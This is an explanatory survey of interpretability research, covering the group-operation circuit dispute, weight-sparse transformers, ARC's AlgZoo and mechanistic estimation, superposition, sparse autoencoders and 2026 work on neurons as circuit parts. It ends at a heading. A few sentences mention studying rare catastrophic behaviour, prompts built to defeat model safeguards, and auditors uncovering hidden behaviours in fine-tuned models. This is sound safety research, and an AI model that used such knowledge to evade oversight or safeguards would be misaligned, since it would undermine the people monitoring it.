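Addition modulo 113 is a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, since two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. Unlike with addition, the order in which shuffles are combined can change the result.

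In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one layer of neurons to combine shuffles, and proposed that the networks use a general version of the angle algorithm. In this algorithm, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices to get the matrix for the combined shuffle. For each possible answer, it then multiplies by the matrix that undoes that answer and adds up the diagonal. For the right answer, that matrix exactly undoes the combined shuffle, which gives the largest possible sum. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the diagonal sum is 2cos(w(a+b−c)).

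Chughtai and colleagues found that two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in their main network's logits, and that test loss fell by 70% when they used only the part of the logits these matrices explained. They also reported finding the matrices in the weights and their products in the neurons, and their ablation results were consistent with this.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons receive only a few distinct values from each shuffle. In their account, a typical neuron helps to check something simple, such as whether the two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. It adds a number from each shuffle:

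| Middle place | First shuffle moves the card from place 5 to here | Second shuffle moves the card from here to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The numbers cancel exactly when the middle places match, meaning the card does go from place 5 to place 1. If the first shuffle moves it to place 2 and the second brings the card from place 1, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2, so the neuron is active and the answer is certainly no. A negative sum also means no, but the neuron's activation is then zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. The answers to all 25 questions of this kind identify the combined shuffle.

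Stander and colleagues tested a consequence of this account. If it only matters whether the two numbers cancel, the network should work better when its neurons output the absolute value of the sum instead of turning negative sums into zero. When they made this change, accuracy was perfect and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account doesn't predict this. They also found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. Finally, they proved that a network using their algorithm would also produce logits that correlate with the diagonal sums, so this correlation, which was part of the original evidence, could not distinguish the two explanations.

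Nanda later used this work to illustrate how easily researchers fool themselves. But the second explanation was also incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The networks contain small sets of vectors, and the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed rearrange the vectors within each set. This finding partly reconciles the two explanations.

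Wu and colleagues then turned the explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and proves a minimum accuracy. The bound has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only make it too low to be useful. A good explanation should give a tight bound faster than trying every input. For the shuffles of five cards, their program ran three times faster than trying every input and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone.

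The dispute is a reason for caution about explanations of much larger models. Both teams could test every input, knew the relevant mathematics and supported their explanations with ablations, yet those explanations conflicted. The decisive evidence came from testing predictions on which the explanations differed, and from requiring that a number be derivable from an explanation.

### Transformers trained to have small circuits

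A network that learns one task has little else mixed into its weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to get similarly clean circuits in language models by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many entries.

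The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other small parts that could reach a target loss. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general performance.

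Gao and colleagues replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average over all the training text. This is a harder test than patching between paired prompts, because patching leaves in place whatever the two prompts share. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, deleting only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

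The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

A circuit for closing nested lists averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough to mean that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute the average, and when they lengthened the list, the full model left out the second closing bracket. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment made it add an extra one instead. Lengthening the list also caused omissions in ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation had predicted errors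 on inputs that nobody had used to find it, which is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness.

These explanations are nearly complete, but each covers a single behaviour rather than a whole model. Gao and colleagues worked through only three tasks by hand. They chose tasks that looked simple, and each took about a day. Some parts of the circuits also respond to other things in the training data, and the circuits do not pass full causal scrubbing.

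Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Making a model wider without adding non-zero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. Changing the "quote type" in a sparse model then changed which quotation mark the ordinary model was more likely to produce. This is promising, but they tried it on only two simple tasks.

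A successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights rather than circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that the same is not true of ordinary models. This makes sparse models easier to understand, but explaining weights individually doesn't show how they work together.

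### What ARC means by a full explanation

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models with 8 to 1,408 weights, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to explain models completely. ARC more or less fully understands one model with 32 weights, but does not fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

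ARC treats an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of how well the model performs. An estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the model's structure, without running the model on sample inputs. It can be very crude, such as an estimate of 10% accuracy for a model that chooses between ten options, made before looking at any weights.

ARC judges an estimate in two ways. One is practical: for the same amount of computation, is its average squared error at least as small as that of random sampling? The other, surprise accounting, is meant to define full understanding. It measures surprise in bits, where an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one. The total is

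total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the weights that the explanation relies on and that could easily have been otherwise. The second is large if someone who knew the explanation would still be surprised by the model's accuracy. ARC counts a model as fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the possible weights. If the total is higher, the explanation treats some facts as coincidences when they must have a common cause.

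### A model with ten weights

The models that ARC has studied most read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. With two numbers, that is simply the smaller one. ARC gives weights, set by hand, that solve this case perfectly with two neurons, p and q. Both start at 0, and on reading a number x they become

new p = ReLU(q − p + x)

new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

where ReLU turns negative values into 0. After both numbers, the first position scores p − q and the second scores q − p.

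| Input | After the first number | After the second number | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | p = 1, q = 0 | p = ReLU(0 − 1 + 2) = 1, q = ReLU(1 − 0 − 2) = 0 | 1 and −1 | First position |
| (2, 1) | p = 2, q = 0 | p = ReLU(0 − 2 + 1) = 0, q = ReLU(2 − 0 − 1) = 1 | −1 and 1 | Second position |

This works for any two numbers, x₀ and x₁. After the first, p − q equals x₀, whether x₀ is positive or negative. After the second, p − q equals x₁ − x₀, so the first position wins exactly when x₀ is the smaller number.

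The trained version has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are less tidy. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 pairs drawn from a normal distribution. The second position's score minus the first's is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions, the model is right as long as the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two contain the line where x₀ = x₁, so there the model needs a₀ and a₁ to be almost equal. They agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The small mismatch tilts the boundary between the two answers, which produces an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000.

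ARC counts the surprise in this explanation as follows:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Surprise that remains given all this | About 0 |
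| **Total** | **About 40** |

ARC judges, without having measured it, that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The practical test gives a clearer result, because random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as accurately as a handful of calculations do.

Checking regions one at a time works only because there are so few. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and this kind of network gets one step deeper with each number added to the list. For the model with 32 weights, which reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that they amount to full understanding.

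### A model with 432 weights

The next model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could not check all of the model's regions, so it looked for features, as other interpretability researchers do. It found simple descriptions for five neurons. The table gives their approximate values after the model reads 3, 5, 1 and 4.

| Neuron | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
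| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 5 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raises the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 1 |
| 6 | The same, ignoring the second-latest number | 1 |
| 1 | The same, ignoring the third-latest number | 0 |

(Each maximum also includes 0, which matters only if the numbers are all negative.)

The maximum with one number left out is useful because it equals the second-largest number when the missing number is the largest, and the overall maximum otherwise. Neuron 1 leaves out the 5 here, so the largest remaining number is 4. The neuron's value of 0 shows that the latest number is also the second-largest. ARC built a model by hand that uses this idea for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time.

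That is a real discovery about the network, but ARC calls the explanation incomplete. Most of the other 11 neurons have many more connections and no such description. The handmade model has 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained model's neurons to them. The descriptions are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors build up. As a result, the explanation does not adequately show why accuracy is 95.3% rather than, say, 90%.

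The modular-addition transformer has more than 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as the smaller network, but researchers understand it much better, so size is not the main difficulty. Its weights fall into a few repeated patterns that mathematicians had already named, whereas most of the smaller network has no known pattern.

Two readers of the announcement have since tried to explain the model. One described four neurons quite accurately in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The other found that the neurons' combined activity follows a spiral over time, with the angle encoding position, and that a smaller adjustment records which of the two largest numbers came first. Neither estimated the model's accuracy, and much of what they reported came from watching the network run, while ARC's standard requires deriving it from the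 weights.

ARC's later work concerns other networks and does not meet the challenge ARC set for the 432-weight model. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives a method for estimating the average output of wide networks with random weights without running them, and it outperforms sampling. ARC is still working on extending the method to trained networks. ARC has also launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, but the contest also uses random networks.

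### Whether ARC's standard measures understanding

ARC tests explanations against random sampling because sampling, though easy, fails on rare events. Running the 432-weight model on 10,000 random lists would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. But if a model does something catastrophic once in a billion uses, a million trials will almost certainly miss it. ARC eventually wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train it until the estimate is acceptably small. It sees beating sampling on ordinary quantities as a step towards that. ARC's *Competing with sampling* bases this goal on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which is roughly that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

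Another advantage of the standard is that a researcher can fail it. An estimate has to account for the whole network and the errors in each approximation, so a plausible description of five neurons is not enough. The dispute over card shuffles suggests that the field needs tests of this kind. The proofs by Wu and colleagues are even stricter because they guarantee a minimum accuracy, but to do so they must allow for the worst case at every step. ARC accepts estimates that could turn out wrong, which should make its approach easier to extend to larger models.

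But a good estimate need not help anyone understand the model, since a computer could calculate the right number through millions of steps that no person can follow. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Surprise accounting is closer to what people usually mean by an explanation because it penalises long lists of unexplained facts. However, it is harder to apply because nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation went into a trained model.

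People can also understand something important about a model without meeting the standard. The researchers who studied nested lists correctly predicted two kinds of mistake, although they had no estimate of their model's overall accuracy. An estimate of average accuracy also applies only to the chosen distribution of inputs. An estimate that is right for normally distributed numbers could be wrong for lists in which every number is negative.

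ARC's standard is therefore a good test of whether someone has explained everything relevant to a model's performance, and a necessary one for ruling out rare failures. But it is too strict for judging whether an explanation is useful. The largest AlgZoo network that anyone has more or less explained by this standard has 32 weights.

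## Neurons or learned features as the parts of a circuit

A list of connected parts explains a behaviour only if someone knows what the parts do. In ARC's 432-weight model, most neurons had no simple description, so the explanation was incomplete. Language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. Llama 3.1 8B, which is fairly small by current standards, has about 459,000 neurons in its MLP layers. The analysis of the indirect-object circuit avoided interpreting neurons by using whole attention heads as the parts and leaving the MLP layers running.

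Around 2022, many researchers stopped treating neurons as the parts of a circuit and began to search for features that combine many neurons. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons. The choice affects how large a circuit is, how exactly it reproduces the model, and whether a person can interpret it.

### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers moved away from using neurons as the parts of a circuit because so many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

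Suppose a network has to record three features but has only two numbers to store them in. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

v₁ = (1, 0)

v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the sum of the active features' directions. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

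| Active features | Stored vector | Read-out | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so the read-out is perfect. When two are active, each is read out at half its true value, and when three are active, they cancel completely.

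The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. If each appears on half of all inputs, 57% do. Bricken and colleagues cite their group's earlier work on toy models, in which superposition arose during training when the useful features were sparse (each usually absent).

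Studied on its own, the second stored number looks polysemantic because it is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. Real layers have far more dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of only about 0.03 in magnitude, so a network could use many more than 1,000 directions with little interference, as long as few are active at once.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

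A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes of polysemanticity, including features that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two neurons store one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons.

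Bricken and colleagues give another case, a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

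An obvious way to prevent superposition is to train models in which few neurons are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues tried this, in the extreme case allowing only one active neuron. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still hard to interpret. They concluded that researchers would have to find the features in ordinary models after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

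Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, which works as follows:

1. Record the activation vector x of one layer on a very large amount of text.
2. Compute a strength for every feature on a long list: f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c). The list usually has many more entries than x, and most strengths should be zero on any one input.
3. Rebuild the activation from the active features: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and has length 1.
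4. Adjust W, b, c and the directions to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty is needed because, with more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions can produce the same vector. It favours combinations with low total feature strength, which usually use few features.

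Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. The autoencoders learned lists of 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers studied one list of 4,096 in detail. They avoided more powerful algorithms because these might find features that the model itself can't access. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is much like an MLP layer, so it shouldn't be able to extract much more than the model can.

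They wanted a decomposition in which people could say when each feature is active, each feature's effect on later computation fit that description, and the features together accounted for a good part of what the layer does.

Autoencoders can reveal features that single neurons don't. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers of that image classifier. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

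### What the autoencoder leaves out

The reconstruction is never exact, and a common way of scoring it makes the error look small. Researchers replace x with x̂, measure how much the model's loss rises, and compare this with the rise from setting the activations to zero. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 with zeros, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2), or 95%, of the loss. But setting a whole layer's activations to zero raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well.

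Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested asking instead how much less training would have made the model equally bad. By that measure, putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made it no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit that spans several layers needs several autoencoders, which may make the loss worse. Leo Gao agreed that the usual score is misleading. Nanda thought the point seemed true but said that the conversion to computing power is hard to do well. Later autoencoders may be better, but researchers still often include the leftover error in a circuit as a separate part, and nobody can say what that part means.

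### Features that change with the size of the list

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary of the work by Bricken and colleagues, describes the number of features as a "knob" for resolution, with more features giving a more detailed view of the model. Being able to adjust the resolution is convenient for browsing, but it means that the parts of a circuit depend on a number the researcher chose.

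The three directions from before show how a longer list can also mislead. Suppose features 1 and 2 sometimes occur together, which produces the vector (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with a fourth place on its list can learn that vector as a direction. It then represents the pair with one feature at strength 1, while the true description needs two, so the sparsity penalty is half as large. With suitable weights, the entries for features 1 and 2 are both zero on this input, and someone reading the list would wrongly conclude that both features were absent.

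In a related fault called absorption, a general feature does not activate on some cases because a more specific feature represents them instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" might not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature. The description "active on words beginning with s" then looks right on most examples but fails on some unexpected ones.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

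Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the kind of control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They did the same for versions of these models with random weights. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each input token with fresh noise every time it appeared.

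For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe each one from examples of text that activated it. The language model then saw new examples with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether those tokens had activated the feature. In the larger models, features from the trained and random versions scored similarly, while those from the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

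The features themselves differed, though. A typical feature in the random models responded to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so a feature can respond only to the word *bank*, and "active on the word *bank*" describes that feature accurately.

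The result therefore shows that a high score for descriptions of features is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The same caution applies to descriptions of neurons. The result doesn't show that features from trained models are illusions.

### Decomposing the weights

Some researchers split up the weights instead of the activations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published such a method in early 2025, and a team at the interpretability company Goodfire published another later that year. Both look for a set of simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. The algorithm runs the model with just the components that seem to matter for an input and adjusts them until the output matches the original model's. In the example above, the three directions form a table of weights with three columns, and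 the natural components are three tables that each keep one column and set the others to zero. Apollo's method recovered components like these from toy models. This approach is attractive for finding circuits because the components are parts of the computation itself, whereas an autoencoder describes only what the computation produced. Apollo's method needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Goodfire's version reduced both problems, but the 2025 experiments still used small models.

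### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether researchers needed to switch from neurons to learned features. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair in two ways.

Those comparisons had represented the MLP layer by its output, where each entry mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, before the mixing. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons than with entries of the output.

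They also changed how they estimated which parts matter. Integrated gradients took ten backward passes in their set-up and gave noisy results. Their replacement, RelP, treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor it had on the current input, and scores every neuron in a single backward pass. They used this simplification only to choose the circuit, and tested the circuit in the unaltered model.

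The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should give "have" a higher probability than "has". Arora and colleagues used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 more to test it. To test a circuit, they first ablated everything outside it by replacing activations with averages, and then ablated only the circuit.

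Switching from outputs to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. RelP eliminated this difference, and about 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the sentence, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Experiments on two Gemma models supported the same conclusion, and neurons also did well when the search used no altered prompts.

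This is strong evidence that neurons should be the baseline, because they come with the model and leave no reconstruction error. It is weaker evidence that they help us understand the model, because the prompts for finding and testing each circuit came from the same patterns, and the model had to choose between only two forms of a verb. The number of connections was also much harder to reduce than the number of neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

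### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues then studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer it, a model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had already traced how another model answers this question, using transcoders, which are learned replacements for MLP layers.

The search found 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers used automatically written descriptions to pick out 23 of them and sort them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor to see how the model's answer changed. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top prediction in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

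Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 such questions tested.

These interventions show that the chosen neurons do roughly what their labels suggest. But the 23 neurons are 9% of those the search returned, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions were meaningful. The other 234 neurons may be doing more than following the simple route from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they say the next step is better methods for grouping and describing neurons.

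### The case that networks are "already clean"

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, goes much further. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, argues that he and his colleagues misread the evidence that first convinced the field that superposition occurs.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron from *Zoom In* detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

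His more important argument is about the original superposition circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of neurons for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. This is a serious problem for the old interpretation, because in the three-feature example, storing the features would be pointless without the read-out. He also says that this was the only such circuit he saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

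He also ran new experiments on image models. InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After he made ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions cover broader concepts, so that one neuron responds to many kinds of car where a larger model has several more specific neurons. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the small versions should instead have been full of arbitrary mixtures.

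This is a good test because the two explanations lead to different predictions. But it concerns image classifiers, and language models have to represent a far wider range of subjects.

### The estimates for language models

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can have a positive or a negative activation, and he examines each side, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

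The new percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this, warns against treating the percentages as precise, and calls the whole essay a "working hypothesis".

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron with one use acquires related uses during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

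The history makes sense of this neuron, but this kind of explanation is easy to apply too widely. Almost any two things can be connected by some chain of associations, so an auditor who already believes that a neuron's uses are related can usually find a link. Following the neuron through training gives better evidence, because it shows whether the steps in the chain happened in that order.

*David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises two further results from the essay. When Cammarata forced layers to work with very few neurons, the neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports curve detectors that appeared only with an autoencoder, which is evidence for learned features over neurons, at least in that older network.

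Even if nearly every neuron is clean, superposition could still exist elsewhere in the model. The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B all write to a residual stream of only 4,096 entries, so most of their output vectors have to overlap with others. Clean neurons alone therefore don't remove the reason for decomposing the residual stream.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, an MLP layer contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token.

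Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations.

They then tried to count how many different functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than judging whether the texts that activate it look similar, and grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic, but the number of modes was small.

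Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A simulation of the neuron based on the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. This test covered only strong activations.
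- The agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last two tests are more demanding than the first. Random text is an easy comparison for a neuron that responds to the Titanic, because few random passages are about ships. Passages about other shipwrecks would better test whether the description is exact. Repairing the damage is more convincing because it ties the description to what the model does with the neuron. Inventing new text that activates the neuron requires the description to hold beyond the examples it was based on.

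A separate project at Anthropic supports the emphasis on what neurons do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

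They also addressed two other old objections. The first was that a direction's meaning changes from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The second was that models spread facts over many neurons. They found that they usually did have to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

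### How many neurons a model needs

A low share of active neurons doesn't make a model easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the ablation on 23 open models, keeping as many neurons as each model needed to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within the same family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
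|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The post also notes that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. If the researcher ranks all the neurons together, 12% is enough.

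These counts show that reading neurons one by one gets harder as models grow. They are compatible with the claim that each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, because a larger model can use more neurons to distinguish more things. A circuit need not have hundreds of thousands of parts, since it covers one behaviour, while these neurons support all the model's predictions on ordinary text.

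### Whether a label explains anything

The choice of text could also affect the results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most useful where a model does something unexpected, so researchers should test their descriptions on unusual material. The post suggests gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

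Even if every label were correct, knowing what each neuron responds to wouldn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce a proof, a plan or a lie. The news report on Cammarata's essay quotes two critics who doubt it has changed much. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

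ARC's 432-weight model supports the objection, since describing some of its neurons did not explain its accuracy. Language models also have attention heads, which a list of neurons does not describe. RelP treats where each head attends as fixed when it scores neurons, so it cannot explain the attention patterns, which were what needed explaining in the indirect-object circuit.

In the Goodfire work, Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's function by its connections to other neurons, so their descriptions include some of the surrounding circuit. Cammarata also presents clean neurons as a starting point for large numbers of circuit experiments, many of which AI agents could run. Working directly with neurons removes the need to train a second network and the doubt about whether that network's features belong to the model, but researchers would still have to work out how the parts combine.

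## Tracing circuits in large language models

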